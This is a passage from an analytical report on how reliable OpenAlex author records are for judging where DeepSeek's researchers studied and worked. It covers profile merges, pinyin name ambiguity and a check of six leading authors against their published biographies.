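Using 222 authors for 2025, the more likely total, moves these limits by 0.3 points or less.

If the records are accurate, the 2025 claim that more than half the researchers were China-only is fairly safe, since it holds for the whole pool if just one of the 22 missing people is China-only. For the same claim to hold in 2026, 34 of the 85 missing people, or 40 percent, must be China-only, which is plausible but an assumption. The 2026 range for the China-only share contains the entire 2025 range, so the two studies can't show whether the share rose or fell.

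The extremes are unlikely. Zegart and Johnston found that the ten people in 2025 who had a profile but no institution had published little and averaged 8.6 citations. Someone with a foreign doctorate would normally have published under the foreign university's name, so probably few of these people have one. Foreign master's degrees are harder to rule out, because many master's students never publish.

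That gap also affects people whose affiliations are on record. The ranges above don't allow for this, because they treat every record as complete. If someone earned a degree abroad but published nothing while there, the record omits that time abroad. Such omissions can only make the China-only share too high and the US-affiliated share too low.

### How two people end up in one profile

Errors in author profiles mostly shift the figures in the opposite direction. According to OpenAlex's help pages, its software can split one person's papers across several profiles or merge different people's papers into one.

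In May 2026, users of the database gave examples on its discussion forum of profiles that merged different people. Augustyn (2026), in *Significant errors in author information*, reported that the profile of Miaosen Pang, an author of a paper on metallic alloys, carried the ORCID of someone who studies proteins. An ORCID is an identification number that researchers register for themselves so that databases can tell them apart. Another user, Jay Pfaffman, replied that the profile of Daniel Schwartz, dean of Stanford's Graduate School of Education, also contained the medical papers of a different Dan Schwartz.

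Chinese names make mistaken identity more likely. About 2,000 Han Chinese family names are in use, but the 100 most common cover around 87 percent of the population, according to *Bridging the Language Gap in Scholarly Data I* (She, Yang and colleagues, 2026). International journals print Chinese names in pinyin, the standard spelling in Roman letters, so names written with different characters can look the same. "Wang Wei", for example, can stand for at least three different written names. When She and colleagues converted the author names on 65,241 Chinese physics papers to pinyin, 81,177 distinct names became 68,601.

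Good software can resolve much of the confusion between authors whose names look the same in pinyin. A method developed by She and colleagues uses shared co-authors, institutions, citations and subject matter, and it did almost as well with names in pinyin as with names in Chinese characters. But they tested it on only 80 pairs of names, and OpenAlex uses a different method.

In *Accuracy Assessment of OpenAlex and Clarivate Scholar ID with an LLM-Assisted Benchmark*, Zhao and Chen (2025) tested how accurately OpenAlex matches papers to scholars. They took 900 scholars each from China, the United States and Europe, all corresponding authors in leading journals between 2019 and 2023. They used a language model with web search to identify each scholar's papers, then compared its lists with OpenAlex's.

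| | Chinese scholars | American scholars |
|---|---|---|
| Papers split over several profiles | 87 (9.7%) | 54 (6.0%) |
| No profile found | 72 (8.0%) | 108 (12.0%) |

Splits were therefore more common among the Chinese scholars. A split can hide a stay abroad if the foreign papers are in a profile that nobody checked. The relevant measure for merges is precision, the share of papers in a profile that belong to the person. Zhao and Chen charted precision and called it "not high" in any of the regions, but they didn't give a percentage of merged profiles. One profile, under the name Zhiguo Zhang, had three unrelated sets of institutions, which probably belonged to three people.

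*Persistence Paradox in Dynamic Science* (2025) reports a more favourable hand check of 100 machine-learning researchers, in which the papers listed in OpenAlex were certainly the person's own in 96 percent of cases. But those researchers had published at two leading conferences between 2003 and 2012, when fewer Chinese scientists took part, so DeepSeek's authors should be harder to tell apart. Even a 4 percent error rate would mean about eight faulty profiles among Hoover's 201. If all eight wrongly listed an American affiliation, they would make up about a sixth of the 49 US-affiliated researchers.

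Such errors matter less for averages over a large group than for classifying individual researchers. *Horizontal and Longitudinal Comparisons Among AI Subfields* (2026) cites an OpenAlex profile for Xiaohong Chen with 19,030 publications, equal to one a day for 52 years. The study still reasonably judged the database good enough for comparing 111,329 authors, because such extreme profiles were rare. Hoover's categories are more sensitive to errors, since one wrongly attributed paper with a foreign address is enough to remove someone from the China-only group.

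Merging two people into one profile also tends to raise the US-affiliated share and lower the China-only share. *What It Costs to Trust a Source* (2026) explains that a merge can only add records to a profile. It can give a researcher who never left Beijing a year in Boston, but it can't remove a year that someone really spent there. The added publications and citations could also make a young team look more experienced than it is.

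In *recent bugs in name disambiguation*, Priem (2024) told OpenAlex users in October 2024 that an import of ORCID data had introduced new errors in matching authors, and that repairs should come in January. Hoover collected its data in February 2025, so the study would include these errors if the repairs were late.

### Hospitals, drug companies and ORCID

Hoover's table of 65 American institutions includes seven hospitals or medical centres, among them Boston Children's Hospital and MD Anderson Cancer Center in Houston, and three drug companies, Pfizer, Amgen and Otsuka. These are surprising places for an AI company's staff to have worked. Hoover lists Boston Children's and Otsuka as current affiliations of people who had recently worked on DeepSeek's papers.

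Some of these links may be real, since AI researchers do work on medical images and DeepSeek hires from outside computer science. But medicine produces a huge number of papers, many by authors with common Chinese names, so false merges would also be likely there.

A few entries probably have nothing to do with anyone's career. One DeepSeek author is listed as affiliated with ORCID, which issues researchers' identification numbers. Another entry is Creative Commons, which writes the copyright licences that many journals print on their papers. The software most likely recorded an identification number or a licence notice as an employer. The table also includes Capital University in Ohio, whose name is similar to those of Capital Normal University and Capital Medical University in Beijing.

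An address can be matched to the wrong institution even when every paper in a profile belongs to the right person. OpenAlex's *When affiliation errors become a research security problem* (2026) puts the precision of this matching above 98 percent for most academic institutions, but lower for companies and small institutes whose names are common words. The median DeepSeek author in the 2025 study had 24 publications. If each carried an independent 2 percent risk of a wrong match, the chance of at least one wrong institution would be 38 percent. The real figure should be lower, because the same address tends to produce the same mistake each time and many wrong matches will be to another institution in the same country. Still, *OpenAlex*, the 2025 description of the database, reports that profiles with dozens of affiliations are common, and that many of these are places where the author never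 worked.

These entries also weaken Zegart and Johnston's point about how widely DeepSeek's authors had spread across American institutions, because errors would produce a similarly scattered list, with most institutions appearing only once.

### Six leading authors

Hoover's records can be checked directly against what others have published about the same people. The Key Team suits this check well because Hoover's text names all eight members with a US affiliation. Allen's College Towns list, or the article containing it, gives the educational history of six of them.

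| Author | Hoover's 2025 record | Published education |
|---|---|---|
| Liang Wenfeng | Several moves between China and the United States | Bachelor's and master's, Zhejiang University |
| Daya Guo | Rensselaer Polytechnic Institute in New York State; Microsoft Research in Britain | First degree and doctorate, Sun Yat-sen University, with Microsoft Research Asia |
| Peiyi Wang | Boston College; moved to the United States and stayed | Tianjin University; doctorate, Peking University |
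| Qihao Zhu | Carnegie Mellon University; also Singapore | Doctorate, Peking University |
| Zhenda Xie | Eight years at the University of California, Los Angeles, and Optica | First degree, University of Science and Technology of China; doctorate, Tsinghua University |
| Zhihong Shao | University of Michigan | First degree, Beihang University; doctorate, Tsinghua University |

None of the six biographies includes an American degree. Hoover's records could still be right, because a list of degrees leaves out visits, and a doctoral student from Peking or Tsinghua could easily have spent a few months at Carnegie Mellon or Michigan. Zhu's and Shao's records could both reflect visits like that, and so could Wang's record at Boston College, but the claim that Wang stayed in America is hard to reconcile with Wang's five DeepSeek papers.

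Xie's eight years in Los Angeles and at an optics society are much harder to explain as a visit. A mistaken merge of Xie's record with that of an optics researcher of the same name would explain them, but neither Hoover's study nor Allen's list identifies such a person, so this remains a suspicion. A mistaken merge is also only a suspicion in Liang's case. The Korea Times also reports that he studied at Zhejiang, and neither it nor Allen mentions a period in the United States, let alone several.

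Guo's British affiliation may come from a different mistake. He did his doctorate jointly with Microsoft Research Asia, and the software may have matched that laboratory's name to Microsoft's British one, though this wouldn't explain the Rensselaer affiliation. Several other DeepSeek authors trained at the same laboratory, so this kind of error could have given more than one of them a foreign affiliation for work done in China.

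Hoover and Allen disagree about individual researchers as well as about the Key Team. Hoover gives Ruoyu Zhang as an example of a researcher who began in the United States, but Allen found that both his degrees were from Peking University. Zhiyu Wu, whom Hoover describes as moving back and forth between China and the United States, also has two Peking degrees. Hoover traces Dejian Yang, a core contributor to R1, from China to the drug-research company Pharmaron in Britain and then to the University of Technology Sydney. Allen found him at a software laboratory at Beihang University in Beijing.

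In other cases Hoover's data look right. For example, the University of Texas at Austin, where Xingchao Liu earned his doctorate, appears once in Hoover's table. The table doesn't name the author, but the entry is consistent with his degree.

If all six Key Team records were wrong and all six people belonged in the China-only group, the China-only share of the Key Team would rise from 14 of 28 (50 percent) to 20 of 28 (71 percent). Among all 201 authors, it would rise from 55.2 to 58.2 percent, and the US-affiliated share would fall from 24.4 to 21.4 percent. In the full group, every ten people wrongly given a foreign affiliation lower the China-only share by five points, and every ten with an unrecorded foreign degree raise it by the same amount, but nobody has counted how many people fall into either category.

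### The Key Team in 2025 and 2026

Comparing the two studies' figures for the Key Team also tests whether the records are stable. The Hoover Institution's count of the team's China-only members fell from 14 to 10, although both studies should cover the same 31 people. The three without data in 2025 can't explain the fall, since adding them could only raise the count or leave it the same. So at least four of the original 14, or 29 percent, stopped being counted as China-only within about 16 months.

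Four real moves abroad in that time would be surprising, because DeepSeek still credited these people on its papers in April 2026. Key Team members also publish more than most of their colleagues (a median of 51 works in 2025, against 24 for the whole pool), so the software has more chances to attach a wrong institution.

The database may have changed as well. In the forum discussion that Augustyn started, Pfaffman quoted an OpenAlex promise of "a complete rewrite of author name disambiguation" by the end of the first quarter. If OpenAlex delivered it before Hoover collected its new data, the second study used new matching software, which might have corrected old errors or created new ones. Either way, the change from 14 to 10 is poor evidence that the Key Team became more international.

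The China-only share of the whole pool fell by only 1.7 points over the same period, but the 2026 pool includes many new people, whose addition could hide similar changes in the earlier authors' records.

### Papers, staff and other companies

Even with perfect records, the figures would cover only the people Hoover chose to count. Leaving out the VL2 and Janus-Pro papers probably changed the 2025 percentages little, since many of those papers' authors also worked on V3 or R1.

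The mix of jobs creates a wider range of possible figures than missing records do. The 47 annotators and office staff among V3's authors are about a fifth of the 2025 pool. Assuming all 47 had known affiliations, the China-only share among the other 154 people would be 42 percent if all 47 were China-only and 72 percent if none were. The true share is surely somewhere between.

Annotators and office staff may also be especially likely to be mistaken for someone else. Someone whose only publications are DeepSeek's has no earlier papers for the software to match. If that person has a common name, the software may attach the DeepSeek papers to an established scientist with the same name.

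DeepSeek also changed who it counted as an author. Its first paper listed 53 people in business, compliance, annotation and design separately from its 86 authors, and 40 of the 53 became authors on later papers. So part of the growth in the author pool comes from crediting more kinds of staff.

The choice of company may also affect the figures, because DeepSeek prefers recent graduates and has recruited mostly in China. Its China-only share could be high even if other Chinese laboratories employ many returnees. Ma and Yang's September 2026 study for the Carnegie Endowment covered a broader group, researchers with papers at NeurIPS 2025, and found that 41 percent worked in China and 34 percent in the United States. In 2022 the shares were 27 percent in China and 46 percent in the United States. Stan (2026) reported in *China overtakes the US in elite AI talent, Carnegie China finds* that Peking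 University and Tsinghua University now rank first and second as workplaces for these researchers. Both are also among the leading institutions in DeepSeek's records.

Ma and Yang also had a better source for education. According to Stan, they took career histories that researchers enter themselves on OpenReview, the website through which NeurIPS receives papers, then processed them with AI tools and had people check the results. A self-reported history can include a degree that led to no publication, and it is less likely to combine the records of two people with the same name. But Ma and Yang traced only about 40 percent of the 25,677 authors, and those with full histories may differ from the rest.

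Their study makes DeepSeek's reliance on Chinese universities look less unusual. Of the researchers they traced, 57 percent had a first degree from China, up from 46 percent in 2022, and more of those graduates were staying there to work. But their headline figures don't include the share of China-based researchers who had never studied abroad, which is needed to judge whether DeepSeek's 55 percent is high or low.

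DeepSeek may not be typical of Chinese AI companies. Yang Zhilin, the founder of Moonshot AI, one of its main Chinese rivals, trained in the United States. One founder's education is weak evidence about a whole staff, so a better comparison would be a count of Moonshot's own authors, made with the same definitions and checked against biographies.
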